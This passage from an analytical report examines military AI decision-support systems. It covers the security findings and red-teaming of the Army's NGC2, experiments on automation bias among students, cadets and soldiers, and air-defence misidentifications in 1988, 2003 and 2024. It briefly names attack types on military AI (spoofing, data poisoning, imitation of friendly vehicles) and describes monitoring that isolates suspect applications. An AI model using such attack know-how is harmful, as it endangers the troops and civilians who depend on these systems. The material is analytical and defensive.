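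The Army did not dispute the findings but said it had dealt with them. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer to do so. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the missing security features already existed in the company's software and only had to be turned on, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025). Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities.

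These replies are plausible, since early prototypes often lack security features and reviews are meant to find the gaps. Press accounts of the memo also do not report that an enemy had exploited the gaps, although the Army would have struggled to find out without logs. Luckey's explanation leaves open why soldiers were using a system with those features turned off.

Public information about later tests is encouraging but incomplete. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators judged the communication links resilient and effective, although the exercise had not fully stressed them. They left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

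In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a week-long mock battle at Fort Irwin, California. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system, which addresses one of the main complaints in the memo. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. If the application was harmless, soldiers lost a working tool to a false alarm. An enemy who learned to set off such alarms could use them as a form of jamming.

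On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready for wider use. The division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" in the official news release, DVIDS's *Army leaders*. By September the III Armored Corps was receiving a baseline version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises and passed its findings to the developers. But no red-team results from July appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether an intruder could still get in and stay hidden.

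### Who can stop a deployment

A red team's findings matter only if somebody has to act on them. Small Wars Journal objects that programme managers can acknowledge a serious finding, label the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. It proposes red teams of data scientists, planners, allied liaison officers and electronic-warfare specialists, with the authority to block deployment. The teams would test for spoofing, data poisoning and imitation of friendly vehicles, and for accidental gaps in the training data.

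Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said at the July announcement that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly. Small Wars Journal replies that a few weeks of testing take less time than the months of suspended operations that could follow an attack on friendly troops. This seems right for flaws that testers can find in weeks, but it is less persuasive for rare flaws that a year of testing might miss. A commander already at war may also reasonably prefer an imperfect system to the spreadsheets it replaces. A veto could allow for these cases by applying only to particular uses. For example, the Army could let units share supply data over a system that red teams can still penetrate, but bar them from using it to approve strikes.

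DOT&E also needs staff to use its authority. It reported in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that the Pentagon had too few red-team resources to imitate its most capable enemies. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts in 2025, and that some of the remaining staff now oversee programmes outside their expertise. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing. The office's staff also worry that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. The Army is buying some NGC2 equipment by that route, though GAO does not suggest that it did so to avoid testing.

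### Working without the system

Even a good red team will miss some attacks, so units also need to be able to work without the system. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article, recommends keeping some stand-alone equipment and training troops to navigate, communicate and fight without networks. It argues that people who can do a job by hand are more likely to notice when a machine starts doing it wrong. For example, if the yacht's crew had been close enough to see the coast, they might have caught the spoofing by taking a compass bearing on it.

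Small Wars Journal proposes that battalion and brigade commanders know in advance when they may turn off a suspect system and what replaces it, and that the system preserve its data for investigators. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000 without it, those 20 cannot keep up the same pace by hand. A commander who keeps demanding the same number of targets will push them to go back to the suspect system or to approve targets they have not properly checked.

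At Fort Irwin, connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2, according to Axios. Others had kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their new tablets. The Army could make whiteboard maps a deliberate practice, but a map copied from a tablet would include any errors on the tablet. Soldiers could use the whiteboard as a check only if it drew on other sources, such as voice reports from soldiers who can see the ground.

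## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments show

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead staff to believe a screen over a voice report from a soldier who can see the ground. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, as when an analyst accepts the label "depot" although a photograph in the target folder shows a playground. In an omission error, a person fails to act or check because the machine gave no alert. For example, a planner who sees no blue outline around a building may never ask whether it is a school.

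Omission errors can be harder to catch than commission errors, which begin with a message that somebody could question. When the system gives no message, the operator may never learn that there was a decision to make.

### Bias, trust and obedience

An analyst can follow a machine that turns out to be wrong without being biased. Suppose a system labels 95 of every 100 buildings correctly, an analyst working alone gets 80 right, and there is no time to look for more evidence. If the analyst always follows the system, five labels will be wrong instead of 20. Accepting those five errors is part of calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. It becomes automation bias if the analyst ignores or never opens an available photograph that would have exposed the mistake. To diagnose automation bias after a bad strike, an investigator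 therefore needs to know what the analyst could have checked and how accurate the analyst had reason to think the system was.

Complacency is a narrower fault than automation bias. It means failing to monitor a system closely enough because the system seems to be working. It can cause automation bias, but it is not the only cause. In experiments with automated aids, some people did not look at the reading that contradicted the aid, some looked and then discounted it, and others looked without taking it in. Only the first group was complacent, and telling the others to look more often may not help them.

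Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that a group with less automation bias does not necessarily have more algorithm aversion. Its members may be better at judging when to use the machine.

They also distinguish automation bias from obedience. If an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers, not the operator's own bias. An officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name, as Abraham's sources described, may have known that some of the names were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders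 accepted. On either account, training junior officers about automation bias would have changed little.

### Why people stop checking

Operators who are busy with another task, such as steering by hand, tend to leave the gauges to a machine that monitors them. Time pressure and the effort of each check strengthen this tendency. The US Army's goal allows 72 seconds per decision. An analyst who spent five minutes reviewing drone video for one target would use the time allotted for about four decisions, while accepting the label takes about a second.

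People have less reason to check a system that is usually right. An analyst who spends five minutes checking each case will find a mistake about every 50 minutes if the system is wrong in one case out of ten, but only about every 83 hours if it is wrong in one case out of a thousand. An analyst who stops checking also has no way to discover that this was a bad decision, because unnoticed errors look like successes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

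A system's high accuracy also changes how much weight an analyst should give to a doubt about one of its labels. In an invented example, an analyst glances at the image behind every label and doubts 90 per cent of the wrong labels, but also 10 per cent of the right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 labels from a mediocre system and 1,000 from a very good one.

| Labels that are wrong | Doubts that are justified | Mistakes if the analyst ignores every doubt | Mistakes if the analyst rejects every doubtful label |
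|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 180 of 260 (69%) | 200 | 100 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 of 108 (8%) | 10 | 100 |

Acting on the analyst's doubts halves the number of mistakes with the mediocre system, where the doubts are usually right, but multiplies it by ten with the very good system, where they are usually wrong. An analyst who correctly learns from experience that doubts about the very good system are usually wrong will then accept nine wrong labels that looked odd at first glance. A slower check of the 108 doubtful cases could find those nine, but would take nine hours at five minutes per case.

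The table counts all mistakes equally, but rejecting a correct label means a missed target, whereas accepting a wrong one may kill a family. With the very good system, rejecting every doubtful label would prevent nine wrong strikes and give up 99 sound ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 11 times as bad as a missed target. Commanders rarely put a number on this, so the analyst has to guess how much caution they want.

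A less accurate system would not necessarily be safer. In the example, the alert analyst with the mediocre system still accepts 20 wrong labels, while the analyst who ignores every doubt about the very good system accepts only ten. But those ten are likely to be hard to spot, because engineers tend to fix the obvious failures first. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs.

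### The early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

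Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. These were on the same screen, so the students could always check the aid against them. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

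| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The "about 6" in the last column is the total minus the other rows, since students without an aid could not follow its instructions.

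The students with the aid still did better overall because it failed on only 12 events, and its benefit on the ordinary events outweighed the harm. If they had relied just as heavily on a less accurate aid, it would have stopped being useful at an accuracy of about 80 per cent. The harm would also count for more if the failures mattered more than the ordinary events, as they do when a failure is an attack on the wrong building.

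The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 81 per cent of the time, but its announcements and instructions were each right 94 per cent of the time. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

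Skitka then tested whether a colleague would help, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, while one also steered and the other also solved arithmetic problems. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, which is evidence against the idea that the number of people who handle a target folder is itself a safeguard. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did training students that they must check. Students who had learned specifically about commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

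In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had eighteen participants decide which friendly units should engage which enemy targets, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. Reliable advice made decisions faster. With the 80 per cent aid, failures reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised information. With the 60 per cent aid, failures of either kind of aid reduced accuracy. A recommendation seems to discourage people from working through the options themselves, particularly when it is usually right.

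These were small experiments on simple aids, mostly with people who had no professional training for the task. They are good evidence that automation bias exists and that people can show it even with the right answer in front of them, but we cannot estimate from them how often a trained officer would accept a wrong target.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran an online experiment in May 2025 to measure automation bias in future officers. The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited from a compulsory course. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same experiment in 2022. They had selected this group from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, taking only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

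Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then made ten identifications, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five harder identifications, an obstruction completely hid one of the three features.

The participant gave an answer and then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

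The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to check the advice. They counted a commission error whenever a participant changed a right answer to match wrong advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
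| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, wrong-advice trials only, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate the problem because they include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The advice was randomly correct in about half the trials, so excluding those roughly doubles the rates. After adjusting for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge and views of AI, the researchers estimated the rate in trials with wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for the cadets (95 per cent range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

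Even these figures include some people who could not have made the error, because their first answer was already wrong and agreed with the advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 11 per cent of those who started with the right answer changed it to match the machine's wrong advice.

The difference between the groups is large and unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove this. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical that it is more accurate than people. But once the researchers controlled for group, neither knowledge of AI nor beliefs about it predicted who made the error. West Point also selects its students, and they may have taken the aircraft-recognition task more seriously than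 the online survey panel did.

The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, and the public scored 52. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive" testing. The gap remained after the statistical adjustment for skill, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The cadets also responded to what they were told about testing. Over all the trials, they changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent after advice from one described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, and it is what Kahn and colleagues mean by better calibration. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate. An officer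 who trusts a system because it is certified as tested therefore depends on the certificate being accurate. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, which suggests that the experiment partly measured a readiness to take advice from anyone.

The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness. Kahn and colleagues argue that it matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on familiarity with technology. But chatbots came into wide use in those three years, and many people learned from using them that a machine can write fluently and still be wrong. A public group tested in 2025 might have done better or worse.

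The figure of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion needs even more caution. The researchers counted every failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection, which gave 229 rejections. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have had correct advice, so this count implies that they rejected it nearly nine times in ten. That seems unlikely, since the cadets were mostly positive about AI. The count appears to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If 77 per cent of first answers were right, cadets would have disagreed with the advice in only about 60 of the 258 trials.

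Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answers. They also conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but this does not follow from the figures if most of the "rejections" were agreements.

Finally, the experiment could not detect omission errors. The cadets always answered before the AI did, and when no advice came they moved on, so they never had to notice something the AI had missed.

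### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The strongest evidence against automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, political scientist Michael Gross and cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the question behind the research. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because AI has limitations and it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for its mistakes.

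Researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, and Shereshevsky reports that the gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians.

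This study's participants resemble a targeting staff much more closely than students watching gauges do. They were military personnel from a country that had recently used such systems in war, and the sample was more than eight times the size of West Point's. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that legal and ethical writers have repeated the claim of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested. He also describes this as a single study with clear limitations.

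A difference in approval rates can show which source participants prefer without showing whether they rely on either source too much. Suppose 60 per cent of participants approve a strike on a human officer's word and 50 per cent approve the same strike on a machine's. They prefer the human source, but if the evidence in the file did not justify the strike, both groups approved it too readily, and half of the people who saw the machine's advice made a commission error. The preference also counts as aversion in the strict sense only if the machine's intelligence was at least as good as the officer's. To measure over-reliance directly, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations that a careful participant could recognise as wrong.

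The researchers also tested explanations. According to Shereshevsky, the gap between human and machine disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the basis for a recommendation. According to the abstract, participants were less averse to the system's advice and evaluated it more thoughtfully. This helps if the recommendation is sound. If it is wrong, the added detail might help a reviewer spot the flaw, or it might make a bad case look well researched. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, warn that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For instance, an explanation that lists three phone calls between a suspect and a known militant gives a reviewer something to check, but it may also persuade a reviewer who does not know that the suspect is the militant's cousin.

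### Australian trainee officers and a camera

An Australian Army study found neither automation bias nor any benefit from AI labels. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments in 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a camera and a remotely controlled weapon. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, and they could click a mouse to fire. Some clips had on-screen labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

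The researchers first showed clear video to 54 trainees. The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly, so the researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need the labels. They darkened and blurred the clips and tried again with 27 other trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels again had no significant effect.

However, an experiment with only 27 people can miss quite a large effect. For one set of blurred clips, the researchers' model estimated that the chance of a correct decision about a uniformed man with a rifle was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. It is surprising that the wrong label went with better decisions, and by so much, but the sample was too small to distinguish the difference from chance. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore means that the evidence is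 weak either way.

The object in the stranger's hand affected decisions far more than the label did. In the clear video, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the stranger in uniform carried a rifle and 32 per cent when he carried an oddly shaped camera. Holding fire was the correct decision for the camera, so about two-thirds of trainees would have shot. The researchers infer from other figures that the trainees hesitated to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions in these clips. If gunners fire despite a correct "camera" label, the danger is that people ignore a useful machine, and a campaign against automation bias could make that worse.

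The trainees had particular reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* that the trainees were told beforehand that the labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels altogether after the first visible mistake. Some found the clips slow and felt no urgency. The trainees could also look directly at the object, which a reviewer with only a track and a category on the map cannot do. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine, and they warn against concluding that such labels would have no effect in battle.

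### From the laboratory to operations

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments gave people different reasons to check. Skitka's students were busy steering, and their aid was usually right. The cadets had only one task and had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. The Australian trainees had a direct view and a labelling system that often made mistakes. Automation bias was strongest where checking interrupted other work and the machine was usually reliable, as we would expect from the mechanisms behind it.

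Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers would let through about four of the wrong ones if they accepted bad advice at the cadets' rate, and about 33 at the rate of Skitka's students. Neither number is a forecast, but a targeting staff needs to know which of these experiments its own work resembles.

It resembles the older one in several respects. Analysts do other tasks while they review, and on a system such as Maven the algorithm's yellow box is on the image before the analyst has formed an opinion. In the West Point experiment, participants answered before they saw the advice, and people who have already given an answer may be more inclined to defend it. Advice that comes first can also affect what analysts look for. An analyst who reads "depot" and then sees trucks will probably think of ammunition.

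The survey's tempo also differs from that of real targeting. A former senior military official told Defense One that the pressure to find more targets grows in any conflict, and that after about two weeks the staff have worked through their prepared list and commanders start demanding new ones. The cadets had only seconds for each aircraft, but the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was waiting for them to approve another strike. The survey therefore cannot show what a staff would do after two weeks of little sleep. Air-defence crews are under even greater pressure, since they sometimes have less than a minute to decide.

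Repeated use could make people rely on an aid more or less. Experiments suggest that a visible failure changes people's reliance more than a run of good results does, and the Australian trainees' comments are consistent with this. If officers regularly learned about the system's mistakes, they might become too wary of it. In a bombing campaign, though, the staff may never find out who was in the building, as Abraham's sources said of many strikes on junior militants. A reviewer in that position sees many approved targets and no failures, which discourages checking whether or not the system is reliable.

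People may be more careful when the stakes are real than in a simulation. The Israeli results support this, since participants were most reluctant to rely on the machine when a strike would harm many civilians. But a reviewer usually learns the expected number of deaths from the same battlefield picture. If the software estimates that a crowded house holds five people when it holds 25, the reviewer sees a low-risk strike and has no particular reason to be cautious.

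## Human error or system error: three air-defence cases

Air-defence crews have made some of the best-documented mistakes with automated systems in combat. When a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, nobody can dispute afterwards what the target was. If the ship or battery recorded its data, investigators can also compare what the sensors measured with what the crew believed. Crews shot down such aircraft in 1988 and 2024 with Aegis, the US Navy system that links a warship's radar to computers and missiles, and in 2003 with the US Army's Patriot missile system.

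### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. The flight was leaving 27 minutes late from an Iranian airfield that airliners shared with fighters. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

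Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, but several of the crew remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the system's data (feet) | What one of the crew remembered |
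|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | 8,000 feet and descending |
| 20 | about 10,000 | descending |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

Other members of the crew had the right numbers. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, showing a climb. The reports that reached Rogers were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer calling out its position began to report, with growing agitation, that it was descending.

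Fogarty could not establish why the altitude reports were wrong. The petty officer may have misread his display, or he may have called out the falling distances, which others took for altitudes. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man convinced he was watching an attack unconsciously made the data fit one. Faulty memory added to the confusion, as Fogarty traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreck 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

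The displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. Operators saw altitude as a number on their small readouts and had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser had one of these readouts directly in front of him, but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

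### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The crew had no "airliner" label to override. The track was first labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator later tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the official report that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. Even so, a common account of the disaster is that the computer was right and the crew ignored it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the official report supports only the claim that it was climbing.

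The system did have some evidence of the aircraft's identity. Warships use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. The codes come in several modes. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus replied in Mode III throughout, with the code its control tower had assigned. That was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, since Iranian fighters sometimes used Mode III too.

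About three minutes into the flight, an operator saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. Fogarty explained this as a matching error like the one involving the truck and the bakery van. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the small area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield until somebody moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computers, which matched replies to tracks automatically, never recorded a Mode II reply from the Airbus.

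The track number has caused more confusion. Vincennes first reported the aircraft to other ships as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131, by most accounts because the nearby frigate USS Sides was already tracking it under that number. The old number then passed to another aircraft. When one of Vincennes's operators called up 4474 for five seconds, he saw a contact 110 miles away. A popular theory is that somebody asked about 4474 during the final minute and was given the altitude of that other aircraft, which was descending.

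Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone could still have asked for the old number, however. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his closest advisers called up on their own consoles, so this theory is possible but unproven.

### How much the false descent mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought they made little difference. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from a partly military airfield, flying straight at a ship in combat and not answering warnings, and that it could have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system's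 data had been his only source.

Rogers announced at 28 miles that he would fire at 20 unless the aircraft turned away. This was well before he received any false altitude, which supports Crowe's reading. But he held his fire at 20 miles and gave the order only after the reports of a descent began, within 20 to 30 seconds of the first one. Crist's reading fits that sequence better, though nobody can be sure what Rogers would have done without those reports.

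The case of Sides is partly comparable. Two of the ship's crew thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and the captain judged it no threat. However, he was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

The Americans had also learned from experience to expect a fighter. Of the 150 aircraft their ships in the Gulf had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. The air-traffic centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Although almost all the aircraft in the sky were airliners, crews rarely had cause to challenge one.

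The inquiry recommended no punishment, and nobody received any. The first public account had repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had described the aircraft as diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the air corridor it should have been in. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor.

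### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the software did mislabel an aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission when a nearby Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Both crew members died.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world. These criteria were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending towards the battery. The Patriot interrogated the Tornado and got no reply, most likely because the aircraft's IFF equipment had failed. The operators believed that a missile was heading for their radar, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

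The operators could check little in that time. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a returning aircraft. The operators could have compared the label with what Iraq was known to possess, but their training had covered generic threats, not how to recognise false alarms. They could also have waited, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting was hard for a crew who thought they were the target.

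On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had also misidentified as a missile, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar that its pilot mistook for an enemy radar.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that the board found a chain of human and machine failures, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software unsuited to the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and its guidance from 2002 made that mode the default. This makes sense against a ballistic missile, which leaves very little time to decide.

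But the board counted only nine ballistic missile engagements in 2003, against about 41,000 coalition sorties. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been for friendly aircraft. An error rate that no operator would notice in training becomes serious when friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by this much. As with the clock fault of 1991, the system was working in conditions its designers had not prepared it for.

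Later human-factors researchers put more weight on training. According to studies that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Army drilled operators in rote procedures instead of training their judgement, and its air-defence units learned a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army then believed that Patriot had succeeded in the 1991 war, which strengthened that habit. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. One researcher concluded that such a system is "de facto a fully automated system" when its operators are badly trained.

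### USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December (GMT), the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they were coming in to land. It had mistaken them for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

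The Navy released its investigation a year later, with names and many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the redacted report. The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, was down. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to intercept drones, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two remaining Super Hornets as "unknown", and at 11:25 the ship began firing.

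The radar had detected real objects, but the crew had no reliable way to tell whose they were. Friendly jets normally identify themselves by answering IFF signals and reporting their positions over Link 16, and both methods had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing IFF data that were out of date or did not match the tracks from the ships' shared radar network. The cruiser had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

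The Washington Times (2025) reports that the sailors on duty had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning, and that none of them knew the IFF was faulty.

That gap in their knowledge affected what they could infer when an aircraft did not reply. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine out of ten objects approaching the carrier are returning jets and one is a missile. If a working IFF fails to get a reply from 2 per cent of the jets, an object that does not reply has an 85 per cent chance of being a missile. That chance falls to 18 per cent if the equipment fails to get a reply from half of the jets, and to 10 per cent, the same as before the IFF check, if it gets no replies at all. A crew that doesn't know how often its IFF fails cannot tell which of these probabilities applies.

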